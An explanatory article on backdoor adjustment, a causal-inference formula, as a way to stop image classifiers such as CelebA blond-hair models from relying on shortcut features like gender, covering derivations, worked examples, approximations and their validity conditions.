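# Backdoor adjustment for removing shortcut features from image classifiers

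## Shortcut features, confounding and the backdoor formula

Backdoor adjustment is a formula from causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates what an intervention would do from data in which nobody made that intervention. The formula averages a conditional probability over the values of a third variable, weighting each value by its frequency in the whole population. Statisticians use it to estimate the effect of a drug from medical records, for example. Machine-learning researchers have applied it, first to text and then to images, to stop classifiers (programs that assign a label to an input) from relying on cues that merely accompany the right answer. It is unrelated to backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model.

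### Hair colour and gender in celebrity photographs

CelebA is a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs from the internet. Paid annotators marked 40 attributes in it, according to *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), and two of these are blond hair and being male. A common exercise is to train a neural network to separate blond people from everyone else, then to check its accuracy for men and women separately. *ExMap* (2024) gives the size of each group:

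| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| Women, blond | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| Men, blond | 1,387 | 180 |
| All | 162,770 | 19,962 |

About 94% of the blond people in the training set are women. Among the women, 24% are blond, compared with only 2% of the men.

Ordinary training adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the average error on the training images as small as possible. The network learns to use anything in the photograph that lowers this error, including signs of gender. Gender alone cannot identify blond people, since most of the women are not blond either, and the best rule using only gender would call nobody blond. But gender helps when hair color is ambiguous. A man with pale hair gets a lower score for "blond" than a woman with the same hair, and on these photographs that adjustment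 is usually right.

In this task, the hair is the target feature x_T, the part of the image that the prediction should be based on. The visible signs of gender are a shortcut feature, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about, so it fails when the data change. Gender itself is the bias variable b, whose values an adjustment would average over.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on this task in the ordinary way. It classified 94.8% of the test images correctly, but only 41.1% of those in the worst of the four groups, blond men, which is worse than random guessing. It got 74 of these images right and 106 wrong. Blond men make up less than a hundredth of the test set but account for roughly a tenth of the network's errors. Correcting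 all 106 errors would raise the average accuracy by only half a percentage point, so the average hides this failure.

The 1,387 photographs of blond men are numerous enough, and the hair in them clear enough, for a network to do better. The original network got at least 99.9% of every group right in training, which suggests that it memorised the blond men it saw and learned no rule that carried over to new ones. Sagawa and colleagues minimised the error of whichever group was doing worst, instead of the average error, and kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Accuracy on the worst group reached 88.9%, compared with 47.8% for the best ordinary network they tested, while average accuracy fell slightly, from 94.9% to 92.9%.

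It is less clear how much of the failure is due to gender itself. *DDB* (2025) points out that blond hair in CelebA is also correlated with long and wavy hair, so a network that misjudges a blond man may be reacting to his haircut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that some of the annotations are inconsistent or wrong. And with 180 test images, chance alone moves the accuracy on blond men by three or four points either way. None of this comes close to explaining the forty-point gap, especially since the other training method closed most of it using the same labels and photographs.

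Shortcut features are still a problem for ordinary training. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports that ordinary training's accuracy on the worst group ranges from 0.20 to 0.84 across settings that cover CelebA and a dataset of birds. The study excluded 33 of its 200 runs because their worst-group accuracy fell below a floor set for their training method, so the true low end may be below 0.20.

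### Why a good test score cannot rule out a shortcut

Developers usually split one collection of images at random into a training set and a test set, so any cue that accompanies the label in training also accompanies it in testing. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows the consequence with a toy problem in which a small network is trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes swapped places, because it had learned location and ignored shape.

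At least three rules fit the original pictures, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). No test on pictures of the same kind can distinguish these rules, and nothing in the training data favours the one the network's makers intended. A larger collection with the same bias does not help.

Classifiers also learn shortcuts in medical imaging, where errors matter more. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

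Nothing in the training images indicates which cue should not count, so the remedy has to supply that information. Testing each group separately does this for evaluation, while backdoor adjustment tries to do it for the prediction itself, starting from a statement about causes.

### Confounders, causal graphs and the do-operator

Ice cream sales and violent crime rise together because hot weather increases both. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) use this example to introduce confounders in *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of their textbook on causal inference. A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even when neither affects the other.

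A causal graph represents such beliefs. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that the first may affect the second. In the ice cream example, arrows run from temperature to sales and from temperature to crime, but there is none between sales and crime. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it rules out an effect altogether. People draw the graph from what they know or suppose about the subject, since the data alone cannot determine it.

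The graph lets us distinguish two probabilities. P(y|x) is the probability of the outcome y among the cases where X happens to equal x. For example, crime is low on days with low ice cream sales because those days are cold. P(y|do(x)) is the probability of y if someone sets X to x from outside, which is written with the do-operator, do(X=x). Closing every ice cream shop would not change the crime rate. On the graph, intervening on X means erasing every arrow that points into X, because its usual causes no longer determine its value, and leaving everything else unchanged.

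In the ice cream case the whole correlation is spurious. More often a real effect and a spurious association come mixed, as in a graph with three arrows:

- b → X
- b → Y
- X → Y

In the textbook's version, b is gender, X is whether a patient takes a drug, and Y is recovery. Gender influences both who takes the drug and who recovers, and the drug itself also affects recovery. For the photographs, X would be the image, Y the label "blond", and b again gender. In *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023) justify an arrow from image to label on the grounds that annotators create datasets by looking at the pixels and then deciding on a label. Whether the rest of the graph suits photographs is contestable.

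### The backdoor criterion

A backdoor path between X and Y is a path that begins with an arrow pointing into X. The graph above has exactly one, X ← b → Y. Such a path can make X and Y correlate, but it carries no effect of X. Measuring the effect of X on Y requires blocking the backdoor paths without disturbing the forward paths, which follow the arrows from X to Y.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl turned this into a test that anyone can run on a graph. He first published it in 1993, and Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, gives the standard statement. A set of variables meets the backdoor criterion for the effect of X on Y if

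1. no variable in the set is a descendant of X, that is, none lies downstream of X along the arrows, and
2. the set blocks every path between X and Y that contains an arrow into X.

Adjusting for a variable means looking at the cases separately for each of its values. This normally blocks any path that runs through the variable. The exception is a collider, a variable that two arrows on the path point into. A path that contains a collider is already blocked, and adjusting for the collider or one of its descendants can open it.

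The first condition prevents the adjustment from removing part of the effect being measured. Suppose the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, and the data record blood pressure at the end of the study. Comparing only patients with the same final blood pressure would hide the part of the drug's effect that comes from lowering it. If no other causes are involved, the correct method is to compare patients who took the drug with patients who did not, without this adjustment.

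The adjustment set can meet the second condition without containing the confounder itself. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give an example in which social class, which was not recorded, influences both a patient's weight and the choice to take a drug, and weight influences recovery. The only backdoor path runs from the drug back to social class, then to weight and on to recovery, so adjusting for weight blocks it. Adjustment cannot block a backdoor path if none of its intermediate variables were measured.

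Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*, warns against conditioning on as many measurements as possible, because adjusting for some of them increases the bias. The causal graph determines which ones do, and a variable's correlation with X and Y is not enough to identify them.

### Deriving the formula

In the graph with arrows b → X, b → Y and X → Y, P denotes probabilities in the observed world, and Q denotes probabilities after an intervention on X, which removes the arrow b → X. By definition, P(y|do(x)) = Q(y|x). Three steps rewrite Q(y|x) in terms of probabilities we can estimate from observed data.

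1. Split the probability by the value of b. This is the law of total probability, which holds in any world: Q(y|x) = Σ_b Q(y|x,b) Q(b|x), where Σ_b means the sum over all values of b.
2. Use the missing arrow. With b → X erased, X and b are independent, so knowing x says nothing about b, and Q(b|x) = Q(b).
3. Return to the observed world. The intervention changed how X comes about and nothing else. The proportions of men and women are what they were, so Q(b) = P(b). The outcome responds to X and b as it did before, so Q(y|x,b) = P(y|x,b).

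Putting the pieces together gives

**P(y|do(x)) = Σ_b P(y|x,b) P(b)**

The right-hand side has no do-operator, so anyone with records of X, Y and b can estimate it without running an experiment. Pearl proved that the same formula holds in any graph without cycles, with b standing for any set of variables that meets the backdoor criterion. He describes the sum as the standard adjustment that statisticians already used when they judged that a set of variables sufficed. They had to make that judgement about hypothetical outcomes, and his contribution was to replace it with an inspection of the graph.

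The law of total probability also applies to the world as observed, and there it gives

**P(y|x) = Σ_b P(y|x,b) P(b|x)**

Both formulas average P(y|x,b) over the values of b and differ only in the weights. Ordinary prediction weights each value of b by P(b|x), how common it is among cases with this particular x. The adjusted version weights it by P(b), how common it is overall.

A single factor can reverse a conclusion, as sex does in Pearl, Glymour and Jewell's drug example, which has 700 patients (357 men and 343 women). Men recover more often than women with or without the drug, but most of the patients who take it are women.

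| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Men who recovered | 93% of 87 | 87% of 270 |
| Women who recovered | 73% of 263 | 69% of 80 |
| Weighted by the men and women in that column | 78% | 83% |
| Weighted by the men and women among all 700 | 83% | 78% |

The drug helps both men and women, but the ordinary comparison, in the third row, makes it look harmful because the patients who took it come mostly from the group with the lower recovery rate. The adjusted comparison weights both columns as 51% men and 49% women, and the recovery rate is then five percentage points higher with the drug than without it.

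The two formulas agree when X and b are independent, as a randomised trial ensures by design. They also agree when b doesn't affect Y given x. In CelebA, X and b are strongly dependent, because a photograph usually shows whether its subject is a man or a woman. For a picture of a man, P(b|x) puts nearly all its weight on "male", so the ordinary prediction is almost entirely P(y|x, male). The adjusted formula gives that term a weight of 42%, the share of men in the training set, and P(y|x, female) the other 58%.

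## How averaging over a bias variable changes a classifier's prediction

In the drug example, every term of the backdoor formula came from a table of recovery rates. This is impossible with photographs because no two are alike, so one cannot count how often a particular image shows a blond person. A trained network has to estimate P(y|x,b) instead.

### Bias labels in training, none at test time

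Landeiro and Culotta, in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, adapted the formula to classifiers. They worked with text, but the procedure is the same for images:

1. Attach the bias value of each training image to the network's input, or to the features that the network computes from the image. For gender, two extra numbers are enough, (1, 0) for men and (0, 1) for women.
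2. Train the network in the ordinary way to predict the label from the image and the extra numbers together. Its output estimates P(y|x,b).
3. Count how often each value of b occurs in the training set. This gives P(b).
4. Run the network on a test image once for each value of b, changing the extra numbers and leaving the image alone.
5. Average the resulting probabilities with the weights P(b).

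The network processes each test image twice, once with the bias variable set to "male" and once with it set to "female", so only the training images need bias labels. Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, contrast this with most work on algorithmic bias, which assumes that the protected attribute is available at prediction time.

Landeiro and Culotta wanted a classifier that keeps working under confounding shift, a change between training and test data in how the label and the bias variable are associated. They make no causal claim about the adjusted prediction. One of their tasks was to predict from people's tweets whether they lived in New York or Los Angeles, and using a certain word does not cause someone to live in either city.

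*Benign Shortcut for Debiasing* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2023) used the same idea on CelebA. Their network turns a photograph into a list of features, and they append a block of zeros for one gender or ones for the other. The last part of the network then predicts the label from the combined list.

### The hair-colour calculation

This example uses invented numbers to show what the averaging does. The input x records only that the hair looks light. Among training images with light-looking hair, 90% of the women and 50% of the men have the label "blond". Women make up 90% of these images but half of all images.

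- Ordinary estimate: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = **0.86**
- Adjusted estimate: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = **0.70**

Each estimate applies to men and women alike, because x contains the hair and nothing else.

A real network also receives signs of gender from the image, so its ordinary output for light-looking hair will be close to 0.9 for a woman and 0.5 for a man. The adjusted output is still 0.70 for both, as long as the network gets gender information from the extra input and not from the image.

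An adjusted estimate of 0.70 is too low for the women and too high for the men. It is the share of light-haired people who would be blond if half of them were men. The adjustment discards information that is useful as long as the test data resemble the training data, but it helps when the association between gender and being blond changes. The table below gives the average squared error on equal numbers of light-haired men and women. The squared error is the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting "blond" as 1 and "not blond" as 0. In the last column the two groups have swapped their rates, so that 50% of the women and 90% of the men are blond.

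| Prediction | Rates as in training | Rates swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for women, 0.5 for men | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0.70 for everyone | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The adjustment here loses 0.04 when the shortcut holds and gains 0.12 when it fails. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, found both effects in clinical notes, where the adjustment helped under a shift in one direction and hurt slightly under a shift in the other.

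Backdoor adjustment changes the prediction because it weights by P(b) instead of P(b|x). Summing over b removes nothing by itself. For example, one of the methods that Landeiro and Culotta tested for comparison predicts the label and the bias value jointly, then sums the probabilities over b. Since Σ_b P(y,b|x) equals P(y|x), this method returns the ordinary 0.86 when its estimates are perfect.

The adjusted prediction also depends on the choice of P(b). Landeiro and Culotta use the training frequencies, which in CelebA are 42% men and 58% women. Zhang, Sang and colleagues weight the genders equally. Both choices treat men and women alike, but they describe different populations and give different probabilities. With the CelebA weights, the adjusted estimate in the example would be 0.58 × 0.9 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.73.

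### Averaging scores instead of probabilities

Two runs per image take little compute, but b can have many values. *Causal Intervention for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) averages over one typical context per object class, which would take about 20 runs per image on one of its datasets and about 80 on the other. It uses two approximations to reduce this to a single run, as do many later image papers.

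The first is the normalized weighted geometric mean, or NWGM. A classifier usually ends in a softmax, which turns a score s_k for each class k into a probability:

P(k|x,b) = exp(s_k(b)) / Σ_j exp(s_j(b))

The backdoor formula takes the arithmetic mean of these probabilities over b. The NWGM takes a geometric mean, in three steps.

1. For each class, multiply the probabilities across the values of b, raising each to the power of its weight: G_k = Π_b P(k|x,b)^P(b).
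2. The G_k do not generally add up to one, so divide each by their sum: G_k / Σ_j G_j.
3. Insert the softmax. For any given b its denominator is the same for every class, so it cancels, leaving exp(Σ_b P(b) s_k(b)) / Σ_j exp(Σ_b P(b) s_j(b)).

The last expression is the softmax of the average scores, so averaging the scores before the softmax gives exactly the NWGM. The approximation is to use a geometric mean where the backdoor formula uses an arithmetic mean.

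In the hair example, the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.671 for "blond" and √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.224 for "not blond". Dividing 0.671 by the sum of the two gives 0.75, compared with the correct 0.70. The arithmetic is easier with odds. The odds of "blond" are 9 to 1 for women and 1 to 1 for men, so their geometric mean is 3 to 1, which is a probability of 0.75.

The error grows as the runs disagree more, and a very confident run has too much influence. If one run gives 0.999 and the other 0.4, the arithmetic mean is 0.70 but the NWGM is 0.96. With two classes, two values of b and equal weights, this never changes the decision, because both means always fall on the same side of 0.5. The decision can change when the weights are unequal. For example, with the CelebA weights, if the run as "female" gives 0.9 and the run as "male" gives 0.01, the backdoor sum is 0.53, so the answer is "blond",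 while the NWGM is 0.34, which gives "not blond".

Much of the theory behind this approximation comes from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, so that a good prediction would have to average over a vast number of thinned-out networks. Baldi and Sadowski (2013), in *Understanding Dropout*, analysed the NWGM as a substitute for that average and derived estimates and bounds for the error. According to *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018), the arithmetic mean and the NWGM belong to different models, and the usual dropout training objective is a lower bound on the objectives of both, so either choice is defensible. In backdoor adjustment, however, the derivation ends in an arithmetic mean, so any gap between that mean and the NWGM is an error.

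### From average scores to an average input

Averaging the scores still takes one run per value of b, because each score is computed separately. The second approximation needs only one run because it averages the input vectors instead. If p_b is the vector that encodes the value b, this approximation replaces the average of the scores for the different p_b with the score for the average vector, p̄ = Σ_b P(b) p_b.

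This step is exact if the scores are linear in the vector. Suppose that s_k(x,b) = a_k(x) + w_k·p_b, where a_k(x) is the part of the score that comes from the image. Then

Σ_b P(b) s_k(x,b) = a_k(x) + w_k·Σ_b P(b) p_b = a_k(x) + w_k·p̄

The second equality fails if any step between the vector and the score is nonlinear. The same problem arises with dropout. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) notes that a single run with rescaled weights gives the exact geometric mean for a single softmax layer, or for a deeper network without nonlinearities. In ordinary deep networks the single run only approximates it, though this seems to work well in practice. *Dropout with Expectation-linear Regularization* (2016) describes the quality of the approximation as largely unknown and proposes to control the approximation error during training.

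Papers on causal adjustment state the linearity condition in their appendices, but it deserves more attention. The derivation in *Causal Intervention for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* relies on the score being linear, but the main text describes a score from a convolutional network applied to the image features and the context together, and such networks normally contain nonlinear steps. Yang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer*, use the same approximation in front-door adjustment, a related formula for unobserved confounders. They state the same condition, concede that the approximation error leaves some of the confounding in place, and add a separate penalty to reduce what remains.

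In Zhang and colleagues' CelebA version, one gender is encoded as a vector of zeros and the other as a vector of ones, and at test time every image gets a vector filled with 0.5. If the last part of the network is a single linear layer, this gives the exact NWGM for equal weights. Weighting by the CelebA frequencies would change the 0.5 to 0.42 or 0.58, depending on which gender has the ones. With a linear layer, this change would shift every image's score by the same constant, so it would only move the threshold for "blond".

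### Why the extra input must absorb the reliance on bias

In the linear case, where the extra input only adds a constant c_b to the score for "blond", averaging over b cannot change the order in which the classifier ranks the images. Each run produces a probability that depends on a(x) + c_b, where a(x) comes from the image. The average over b, whether arithmetic or geometric, then rises with a(x) and depends on nothing else in the image. If a(x) is higher for a woman than for a man with the same hair, her averaged prediction is higher too. Averaging can still change the probabilities and the threshold, but removing the bias has to happen in training, by keeping gender out of a(x).

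Landeiro and Culotta start with linear regression to explain how an extra input can do that. Suppose the outcome follows y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂b plus noise, and b follows b = δ₀ + δ₁x plus noise. Regressing y on x alone gives x the coefficient β₁ + β₂δ₁. The extra term β₂δ₁ is omitted variable bias, the part of b's association with the outcome that x picks up because it is correlated with b. Including b in the regression brings the coefficient of x back to β₁.

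This repair works because b varies among cases with the same x, so the regression can separate their effects. In photographs, b hardly varies once the image is known. Suppose that one image feature equals b exactly, with 1 for women and 0 for men. The network gives this feature the weight w₁ and gives the extra input, v·b, the weight w₂, where v is a scaling factor that the designer chooses. Gender then contributes (w₁ + v·w₂)·b to the score. The training data determine only the total, r = w₁ + v·w₂. The network can therefore fit the data equally well by putting all of r on the extra input, which makes it unbiased after averaging, or all of r on the image feature, which leaves it as biased as before.

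Something other than the data has to settle the split. Training often includes a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which favours many small weights over a few large ones. To find the split with the smallest penalty:

1. Substitute w₁ = r − v·w₂ into w₁² + w₂².
2. Set the derivative with respect to w₂ to zero: −2v(r − v·w₂) + 2w₂ = 0.
3. Solve for the weights: w₂ = v·r/(1 + v²) and w₁ = r/(1 + v²).

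A fraction 1/(1 + v²) of the classifier's reliance on gender therefore comes through the image. This fraction is 1/2 at v = 1 and 1/10 at v = 3. Averaging over b removes only the reliance that comes through the extra input.

In the hair example, r is the difference between log-odds of 9 to 1 and of 1 to 1, which is ln 9, or about 2.2. If the penalty is too weak to change r itself, the backdoor sum comes out as follows:

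| Scaling of the extra input | Share left on the image | Prediction for women | Prediction for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra input | all | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| v = 1 | 1/2 | 0.825 | 0.625 |
| v = 3 | 1/10 | 0.727 | 0.689 |
| v = 10 | 1/101 | 0.703 | 0.699 |

At v = 1, the procedure follows the formula exactly, but its predictions are still 20 points higher for women than for men with the same hair.

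The same result holds without a penalty. In plain gradient descent, the update to a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so each step changes w₂ by v times as much as w₁. If both weights start at zero, w₂ always equals v·w₁, and the image's share is again 1/(1 + v²).

Several image features usually reveal gender, such as a beard, make-up or a jawline. If m features each reveal it perfectly and on the same scale, then by the same calculation, m/(m + v²) of the reliance stays on the image. With 100 such features, an extra input at v = 1 absorbs about 1% of the reliance, and one at v = 10 absorbs half. Repeating the extra input has the same effect as scaling it up, so a block of 100 zeros or ones, the length that Zhang, Sang and colleagues chose, counts as much as a single input with v = 10.

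Landeiro and Culotta give a less formal version of the argument. Their texts have thousands of word features, but adding two for the bias variable can still matter because of weight undertraining, in which a few highly predictive inputs keep the weights of weaker ones small. In the classic example, a self-driving system trained on roads with a prominent ditch along the side did badly where there was no ditch. Landeiro and Culotta cause undertraining deliberately, using the bias variable as the highly predictive input. They multiply it by v, which is equivalent to dividing the penalty on its weight by v², and in their experiments the weights of gender-related words moved close to zero.

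When the bias labels contain errors, the extra input absorbs less of the classifier's reliance on the bias. If the image shows gender reliably but some gender labels are wrong, the image becomes a better source for gender than the labels, and the classifier starts to favour it. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, describe two effects of such errors. The recorded bias variable correlates less with the class label, which lowers the weight of the extra input, and it becomes harder to tell which other features go together with the bias variable. Both effects leave more of the reliance in the image features, where averaging over the bias variable doesn't remove it.

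The calculation with fixed features probably overstates absorption in deep networks. A deep network learns its own features and can make a gender feature larger during training, which undoes the advantage of a large v. Absorption therefore needs to be measured in each case. Zhang and colleagues found a CelebA task in which changing the extra input barely changed the output.

### Weighting, balancing and randomising

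The adjusted estimate of 0.70 describes a population in which light hair is as common among men as among women. Averaging at test time is one way to estimate it. Another is to make the training data resemble that population and train an ordinary classifier, which needs no extra input and runs only once per test image.

Inverse probability weighting follows from the backdoor formula because P(y|x,b)P(b) = P(x,y,b)/P(x|b). It weights each training case in proportion to 1/P(x|b), so cases that are unusual for their group count more. Suppose 100 light-haired training images show 90 women (81 of them blond) and 10 men (5 of them blond). Since the whole collection has as many men as women, light hair is nine times as common among the women, so each light-haired man counts nine times as much as each light-haired woman. The weighted share of blond people is (81 + 9 × 5)/(90 + 9 × 10) = 126/180 =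 0.70.

Balanced sampling also gives 0.70 on average, but it does so by discarding images. It keeps all 10 images of men and a random 10 of the images of women, and on average 9 + 5 = 14 of these 20 show a blond person. The methods differ in how much their estimates would vary from one training set to another. The standard errors below assume fixed numbers of men and women.

| Method | Images used | Expected estimate | Standard error |
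|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frequency | 100 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Backdoor sum | 100 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 100 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Balanced subsample | 20 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

All three corrections more than double the standard error because half of the estimate now depends on ten men. Discarding the images of 80 women increases the error only slightly more. The backdoor sum and the weighting give identical results here because both use raw frequencies. The backdoor sum can do better if a model estimates P(y|x,b) and uses the women's images to help learn what blond hair looks like on men. It will do worse if what the model learns from women doesn't apply to men.

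The weights are harder to find for whole photographs, because nobody can estimate P(x|b) for an individual image, and a photograph that plainly shows a woman has no similar photograph of a man to weight more heavily. In practice, people balance the label against the bias variable. Landeiro and Culotta test a version of this that keeps equal numbers of examples for every pair of label and bias value. They warn that it can discard much of the data and scales badly to several bias variables. In CelebA, a balanced set would keep only about 3% of the training images because blond men are so rare.

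Weighting the four CelebA groups equally instead of discarding images would make each blond man count about 52 times as much as each woman who is not blond. This keeps all the data but makes the network more likely to memorise the blond men. Their training errors would then be close to zero, so multiplying them by 52 would change little.

Landeiro and Culotta also try matching, which pairs each training example with one that has the other label but the same value of the bias variable, such as gender. They then train the classifier to tell the two apart, and gender cannot help because it is the same for both examples.

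Balancing the label against gender has a similar aim to the backdoor formula, but it estimates a different number. Suppose the example has 2,000 images, half of them of women, in which 450 women and 50 men have light-looking hair and nobody with dark-looking hair is blond. If the four groups of label and gender get equal weight, a person with light-looking hair has a 0.95 probability of being blond. Part of the increase comes from making blond people half of the data, up from about a fifth. Weights that keep the original share of blond people and only make label and gender independent still give 0.84. The backdoor formula breaks the link between hair and gender without changing P(y|x,b), whereas balancing breaks the link between label and gender, which also changes P(y|x,b). Because the two methods estimate different quantities, a difference in their test scores need not mean that one of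 them estimated its quantity badly.

Randomising the backgrounds comes closest to a real experiment. Liu and colleagues give the example of sea turtles and tortoises, where most pictures of sea turtles have blue water behind the animal. Cutting out the animals and pasting them onto randomly chosen backgrounds makes background and animal independent, so P(y|x) equals P(y|do(x)) for the animal. *Causal Intervention for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* describes the physical version as the ideal, in which one could photograph any sofa in any setting and no adjustment would be necessary.

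Randomisation needs no bias labels, and it adds images rather than removing them as balancing does. It can place a tortoise in front of the sea a hundred times, even if the original collection has no such photograph. However, it requires separating the animals from their backgrounds, and the pasting can leave artificial-looking edges. The method suits backgrounds, which occupy their own part of the picture, but not gender, because a person's hair can't be pasted onto a randomly chosen face without changing how the hair looks.

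## What must be true for the adjustment to be valid on images

The backdoor formula assumes a graph in which b affects the image, b affects the label and the image affects the label. Medical knowledge can support such arrows for a drug and a recovery, but every one of them is open to dispute for photographs. The formula also needs the right variable, data on every combination and probabilities that hold where people use the classifier. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) point out in *Causal Machine Learning* that causal assumptions often can't be tested with the available data. Defending them takes an argument about how the pictures and labels were produced.

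### Whether the image causes the label

A label can cause an image. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues give the example of a person who intends to write a 7 and so moves the pen in a way that leaves an image of a 7 on the paper. They call inferring a cause from its effect anticausal prediction, and they consider it ubiquitous in machine learning. By the same reasoning, a cow in front of the camera causes both the cow-shaped pixels and the label "cow".

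The argument for the opposite arrow, from image to label, is that annotators label what they see. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2021) adds that if annotators work from the image alone, the image causes the label and nothing confounds the two. Gender can then affect the label only through the image, so the graph has no separate arrow b → Y and no backdoor path from the whole image to the label. P(y|x,b) equals P(y|x) for every b, so an exact adjustment averages identical values and returns the ordinary prediction.

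*Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* (2026) averages over learned artefacts in magnified images of skin. It names S → X → Y as the backdoor path to block, where S stands for the artefacts, X for the image and Y for the diagnosis. But this path reaches Y through the forward arrow from X to Y. If the artefacts have no other route to the diagnosis, there is no confounding to remove.

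Confounding comes back when X is only part of the image. In Wang and Jordan's graph, an unobserved common cause, such as the design of the picture, makes the pixels correlate, so grass tends to appear with a dog's face. They therefore ask what would happen to the label if someone switched a single feature on or off. In the earlier hair example, x also captured only part of the image. It recorded whether the hair looked light, while the annotators saw the exact shade, and gender helped predict the detail that x left out. A finer description of the hair would have narrowed the gap between men and women without any adjustment.

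In the main graph of Liu and colleagues' survey, the target feature is a hidden factor, such as the animal in front of the camera, that generates the image. The adjustment formula is hard to apply to this graph because nobody observes the factor directly. According to Liu and colleagues, papers on backdoor adjustment instead treat the target feature as information decoded from the image. This reverses the arrow between the two, so that the image affects the feature and the feature affects the label, and b now meets the backdoor criterion for image and label. Liu and colleagues say that the papers make this assumption implicitly, and that its advantage is that nobody has to model the hidden factor. That makes the assumption convenient, but it isn't evidence for the direction of the arrow.

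Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect carries no information about how common the causes are. Under this assumption, extra unlabelled images are useless for learning P(y|x) if images cause labels, but can help if labels cause images. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports that a meta-analysis of published benchmarks agreed with this prediction. So if unlabelled images improve a classifier, that is some indirect evidence against an arrow from image to label, provided the assumption about mechanisms holds.

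The direction also determines how a classifier without the shortcut should behave. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, study predictors whose output would stay the same if b had been different and everything that b does not influence had stayed as it was. They prove that such a predictor has to meet different conditions in the two graphs:

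- If the label causes the image, the predictions are independent of b among cases with the same label. Blond men and blond women get the answer "blond" equally often.
- If the image causes the label and b and the label share a common cause, the predictions are independent of b overall. Men and women get the answer "blond" equally often.

In CelebA, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so a perfect classifier of blond hair meets the first condition but not the second. Veitch and colleagues warn that the two conditions are generally incompatible, and that enforcing the wrong one can discard useful information or leave the shortcut in place.

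### What the formula returns when the object causes the image

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, use the example of telling cows from penguins, where cows usually stand on grass and penguins near snow. Suppose that half the pictures have grass and half have snow, and that cows make up 90% of the animals on grass but 10% of those on snow. In one blurred picture, the animal's outline is three times as likely for a cow as for a penguin, on either background. (These numbers are invented.)

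1. On grass, the odds of a cow are 9 to 1 before anyone looks at the outline. The outline triples them to 27 to 1, a probability of 0.96.
2. On snow, the odds go from 1 to 9 to 1 to 3, a probability of 0.25.
3. The backdoor formula averages the two with equal weights and gives 0.61.
4. If cows and penguins were equally common on both backgrounds, the odds would go from 1 to 1 to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75.

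There is a strong case for the balanced answer, 0.75, because three quarters of the pictures with this outline show a cow whatever the mix of backgrounds, as long as half of all pictures show cows. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) prove a general version in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*. In their graph, the label and the bias variable are correlated, and both generate the image. The best predictor for the balanced population uses only the target feature, and its expected error stays the same however the association between the label and the bias variable changes, provided the label frequencies stay fixed.

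The 0.61 is not a causal effect either. Retouching a photograph of a penguin to look more like a cow does not change which animal was photographed, so in this graph P(y|do(x)) equals P(y), or 0.5. The backdoor formula fails here because the arrow from label to image is itself a backdoor path, with no intermediate variable to adjust for.

The formula is still useful in the anticausal graph if it is applied in the other direction, to the probability of the image given its hidden cause. Liu and colleagues make this adjustment and then use Bayes' rule to get back to the label. If the label is used in place of the hidden cause, the prediction is proportional to P(y) Σ_b P(x|y,b)P(b), which gives 0.75 for the blurred picture. Makar and colleagues reach the same population by weighting each training image by P(y)P(b)/P(y,b). These are the weights from the previous section that keep the overall share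 of blond people, and the number estimated with them is the right target in the anticausal graph.

With two classes, the normalized weighted geometric mean averages the log-odds. It also gives 0.75 in this example, since the geometric mean of 27 and 1/3 is 3, and odds of 3 are a probability of 0.75. This is a coincidence that arises because the initial odds on the two backgrounds, 9 and 1/9, multiply to 1 and cancel, which the odds in CelebA do not. The second column below uses the group sizes of CelebA's training set and an invented photograph whose hair is eight times as likely for a blond person as for anyone else.

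| | Cows and penguins | Blond hair in CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the label in each group | 90% and 10% | 24% and 2% |
| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | 3 | 8 |
| Balanced answer | 0.75 | 0.58 |
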